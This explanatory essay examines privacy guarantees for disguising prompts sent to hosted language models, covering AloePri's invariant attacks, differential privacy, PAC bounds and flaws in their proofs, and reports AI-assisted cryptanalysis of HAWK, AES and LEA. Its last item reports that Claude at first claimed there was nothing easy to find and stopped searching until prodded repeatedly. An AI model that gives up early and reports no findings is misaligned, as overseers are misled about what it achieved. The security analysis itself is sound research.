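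AloePri's designers wrote adaptive attacks. They listed six products of weight matrices in which the key matrices cancel, ran vocabulary matching on these products in many layers, and combined the results by a vote on each token. They also looked for invariants that a host could use.

Shuffling a vector's entries does not change their average. Suppose a token's embedding, multiplied by a feed-forward weight matrix, gives (2, 7, 3). The client might shuffle this into (7, 3, 2), but the average is still 4. The host can collect one such average from each layer and identify the token by matching them against averages computed from the public model.

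Rescaling also leaves the other invariant unchanged. If two tokens have the values 3 and 4 in some query coordinate, the first token's share of the sum of squares is 9/25, or 0.36. Multiplying both values by 10 gives 900/2,500, which is still 0.36. A matrix version of this share is also unchanged by the rotations that AloePri applies to queries. Noise and the shuffling of attention heads disturb these invariants, and at the recommended settings the invariant attacks recovered 5.95% of tokens from Qwen2.5.

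This makes AloePri's scores better evidence than scores from borrowed attacks would be. But the people who wrote the attacks also wanted the scheme to survive them. Lin and colleagues believe that their tests "encompass almost all privacy threats" to schemes of this kind, yet the tests do not include an attack that learns from the client's own unlabelled prompts, as DeepInvert does.

The results also differ between models, and the reason can't be determined from the scores. With half the recommended noise in the embedding table, the attack recovered only 2.57% of tokens from Llama-3 but more than 30% from Qwen2.5. Either the disguise works better on Llama's weights or the attack works less well on them, and only the first would protect a hospital using the scheme.

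### Differential privacy

A formal limit doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks. The best-known is differential privacy. A randomised disguise M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ that count as neighbours and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget. Suppose the host considers "positive" and "negative" equally likely to be the original word at some point in a note. With a budget of 1, seeing the disguised word can move the odds from 1:1 to at most e:1, or about 2.7:1, so the host can be at most 73% sure of either word. This limit holds for an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of background knowledge.

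The strength of the guarantee depends on the budget and on which inputs count as neighbours. If the definition covers one token at a time, the budgets of all the tokens that differ between two notes add up, so a 1,000-token note at ε = 1 per token could use a total budget of 1,000. Lin and colleagues compared AloePri with Santext at a budget of 3 and with a similar scheme, RANTEXT, at 30. The odds can shift by a factor of about 20 at ε = 3 and about 10 trillion at ε = 30.

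The disguise must also satisfy the proof's assumptions. Noise gives a guarantee only if the designers first limit how much two inputs can differ, as DP-Forward normally does by rescaling the hidden states. Huang and colleagues point out that TextObfuscator omits this step.

Lin and colleagues, too, left out the rescaling when they tested DP-Forward on Qwen, because it would have reduced accuracy too much. Their attack recovered 77% of the tokens at a nominal privacy budget of 5. DP-Forward's privacy guarantee doesn't hold without the rescaling, so the result is evidence against the version they tested but not against the guarantee.

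Schemes that replace words with similar ones often use a distance-based version, called metric differential privacy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, for example between their embeddings. Take a budget of 1. If "fever" and "temperature" are 0.5 apart, the odds between them can shift by a factor of at most 1.65. If "fever" and "invoice" are 10 apart, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

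The host may therefore become certain that the note is about a fever but remain unsure of the exact word. This can be a reasonable compromise for location data, where someone may be willing to reveal their city but not their street, but in a psychiatric note the general subject may be the secret. The budget also can't be interpreted without the unit of distance, since multiplying all the embeddings by ten makes every distance ten times as large.

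### Mutual information and PAC privacy

Mutual information measures how much the disguised data Y reduces the host's uncertainty about the secret X, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before the host sees Y, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A test result that is equally likely to be positive or negative has one bit of uncertainty, and a token drawn uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 has about 17 bits.

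A bound on mutual information holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it limits only the average leakage and assumes the data follows a particular distribution. Suppose a faulty client sends one note in a thousand undisguised and hides the rest perfectly. The host learns only 0.1% of the information on average, but it can read some patients' notes in full.

The measure is also too strict for ordinary encryption. Given unlimited time, a host could find a CKKS key by trial and error, so the ciphertexts and evaluation keys together contain nearly all the information in the prompt. The prompt is safe because nobody knows how to extract that information in a reasonable time.

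Researchers have to estimate mutual information for real text, and the estimates can mislead. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate it for several schemes. They estimated 2.81 for Santext, where the host could read 62.9% of the tokens directly, and only 1.11 for SGT, which adds learned noise to embeddings. A trained attack recovered 98.6% of SGT's tokens, even though its lower estimate implied that it was safer than Santext. For DP-Forward, the estimate exceeded the theoretical maximum.

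Lin and colleagues explain that an attack may fail to use all the information that leaks. That could explain a low recovery rate alongside a high estimate, but SGT had a high recovery rate and a low estimate. An attacker cannot extract information that isn't there, so the estimate was either too low or left out information the attacker got from neighbouring tokens. AloePri's estimate of 0.08, the lowest of all, came from the same method.

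PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct" privacy, turns mutual information into a limit on an attacker's success. The designer first chooses a distribution for the secret and a goal, such as naming a token. Let p₀ be the best possible chance of success before the attacker sees the disguised data, and p the best chance afterwards. Then

p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; Y),

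with the information measured in natural units, so that one bit is 0.69.

If one bit leaks about a token from Llama's vocabulary, p₀ is 1/128,256 and the formula limits p to about 8%, but if the bit is about a yes-or-no test result, p₀ is 1/2 and the formula allows p to reach 100%. The guarantee covers every attacker with the chosen goal, however powerful, but a different goal requires a separate calculation.

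### AloePri's bounds

Lin and colleagues prove that for any scheme that disguises only the data, some covariant scheme has the same error and leaks less. The proof supports the general idea of changing the weights as well as the data, but it does not show that AloePri is such a scheme, or how much less it leaks.

They then divide what the host learns about the secret permutation into a static part, which comes from the transformed weights, and a dynamic part, which comes from the disguised prompts. The total is at most the sum of the two if the client chooses the permutation independently of its text.

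The formula for the static part is less well justified, because it assumes that the client draws its weight transformations from a finite group, a finite set in which combining any two members gives another member. AloePri draws its key matrices from continuous distributions, and these matrices lengthen the vectors, so they do not form such a group.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the length of a random noise vector has the same distribution as the absolute value of a single standard normal number, which is true only in one dimension. That absolute value is below 2 about 95% of the time, while a vector of 4,096 such numbers has a length of about 64. Lin and colleagues use this step to subtract a term from the leakage, so their formula may understate it.

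A separate bound uses PAC privacy to limit the chance p that a host finds a token's substitute by studying the weights. With n tokens in the vocabulary, p₀ is 1/n, and the left side of the PAC formula is at most

((n − 1)/(2n)) · log det M.

The matrix M relates the spread of the numbers in the embedding table and the final matrix to the noise the client adds to them. The key matrices do not appear in M, so the bound reflects only the protection that the noise provides.

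Lin and colleagues give only a formula for this in their security analysis, but their recommended settings allow a rough calculation. The noise in the embedding table is as large as the table's variation, so if the coordinates are uncorrelated, each can reveal up to ½·log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The noise in the final matrix is only a fifth as large as that matrix's variation, so each coordinate can reveal up to ½·log₂(1 + 25) = 2.35 bits.

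For vectors of 4,096 numbers, this adds up to about 11,700 bits, while identifying a token takes only 17 bits. The bound therefore does not rule out a host identifying every token. Correlations between coordinates would lower the total, but it would have to fall nearly 700-fold before the bound ruled out complete recovery.

Lin and colleagues give no numerical limit for the dynamic part, because it depends on the client's text, and rely on their frequency attacks instead. The PAC bound therefore does not cover a host that reads the traffic, as any real host can.

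An appendix adds a theorem on a Rényi version of metric differential privacy, which limits an average of the odds instead of the worst case. The theorem assumes that the client replaces tokens at random before permuting them, which AloePri as tested does not do. Without that step, the theorem's privacy budget becomes (n − 1)·ε₂, where n is the vocabulary size and ε₂ depends on the noise in the weights. Even if ε₂ were 0.001, the budget for Llama's vocabulary would be about 128 per unit of distance.

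None of these results gives a hospital a usable limit on what the host can learn. The evidence for AloePri remains its attack scores.

### Proofs also rest on failed attacks

Defenders of obfuscation can reply that computational proofs have a similar weakness, since they rest on assumptions that someone may yet break.

A good example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let anyone check who sent a message. HAWK's security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, which concerns regular grids of points in many dimensions. The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

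Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently. One of the model's agents dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another found the symmetry and a way to use it.

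The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The public attack code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the security their designers promised.

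Other candidates have done worse. During an earlier round of standardisation, researchers completely broke one, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Proofs can fail too, as Merbaum and colleagues showed for the proof in "Slalom at the Carnival". They also cite VERITAS, a method for checking computations on encrypted data, whose main encodings other researchers later broke.

Mythos Preview had much less effect on AES, the most widely used cipher for data, which experts have studied since before it became a standard in 2001. Again for about $100,000, the model sped up the best attack on a version of AES weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7, making it 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and does not affect the full cipher.

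The model's gains were far larger against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The three cases are consistent with the view that long scrutiny leaves less for a new attacker to find, but they are too few to establish a rule.

### What cheaper attacks change

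Cheaper cryptanalysis weakens the evidence that most unproved schemes for disguising data are secure. Often only a new scheme's designers and perhaps one outside team have tried to break it. For $100,000, a host can now buy the kind of search that found a weakness two years of expert review had missed. The host can also store a hospital's traffic and repeat the search with each new AI model.

Disguises are well suited to automated attack because success is easy to check. An attacker can disguise some text with its own keys and check whether the attack recovers the words. Anthropic's researchers could similarly confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but two of them needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result.

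Designers can run the same searches before they publish. A disguise that survived a serious search would deserve more confidence than today's schemes do. Surviving one would also increase confidence in a mathematical assumption, most of all in a newer one such as the version of learning parity with noise (LPN) that Maverick uses.

Provable security also carries a risk, because many systems rely on the same few assumptions. A fast attack on ring learning with errors would expose every CKKS-encrypted prompt that a host had stored, whereas breaking a signature scheme does not reveal old messages. Anthropic reports that the attack on the signature scheme HAWK is specific to HAWK and does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

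A well-studied assumption still has advantages a new disguise lacks. Cryptographers can estimate how much computation the best known attack needs at each key length, so when an attack improves they can often restore the security margin with longer keys. Doubling HAWK's keys would do this, though it would remove much of the scheme's appeal. AloePri's designers have less room to adjust. More noise lowers accuracy, and when they made the key matrices more random by raising a setting from 0.3 to 3.0, the model's accuracy collapsed in 16-bit arithmetic.

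The assumptions behind CKKS and LPN masks also concern random numbers that the client draws, so they don't depend on the prompt or the model. AloePri's protection depends on the weights it disguises, which is why the same attack can recover 2.57% of tokens from one model and 25% from another. Experience with one model is therefore weaker evidence that AloePri will be secure on another.

### Tests before use

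The attacks on earlier schemes suggest what a hospital should ask for before it trusts a new one:

1. **A choice between two prompts.** This is the game that defines provable security. If the scheme fails it by design, as AloePri does when a token repeats, the designers should list exactly what the scheme reveals.
2. **Hostile inputs.** The attacker submits vectors of zeros, one token repeated many times, and lists of drug names. Simple inputs like these exposed the secrets of TransLinkGuard and KV-Cloak.
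3. **Long use.** The attacker gets months of traffic under one secret, along with any transformed weights and the public originals.
4. **Outside attackers.** People with no stake in the scheme get the full code, make as many practice keys as they like, and write attacks for this scheme in particular. The designers of InstaHide and NeuraCrypt invited such attacks with public challenges.
5. **Weakened versions.** Each attack should succeed when the designers remove part of the disguise. AloePri's team did this with the attack on internal states. An attack that also fails against the weakened version provides no evidence about the full one.
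6. **Complete scores.** The designers report the recovery of sensitive tokens, the worst individual prompts and the results with candidate lists, next to the scores for unrelated text. They measure accuracy on the same model at the same settings.
7. **Numbers in every formula.** Any formal bound should come with its value at the recommended settings, for a whole conversation and not just one token. A bound that allows 11,700 bits of leakage about a 17-bit secret doesn't count as protection.
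8. **A serious search by a strong AI model.** The designers should publish the budget and the instructions as well as the result. In Anthropic's first attempts on AES, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find and did not look much further. It found the new attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to keep looking for original ideas, and after days of further work.
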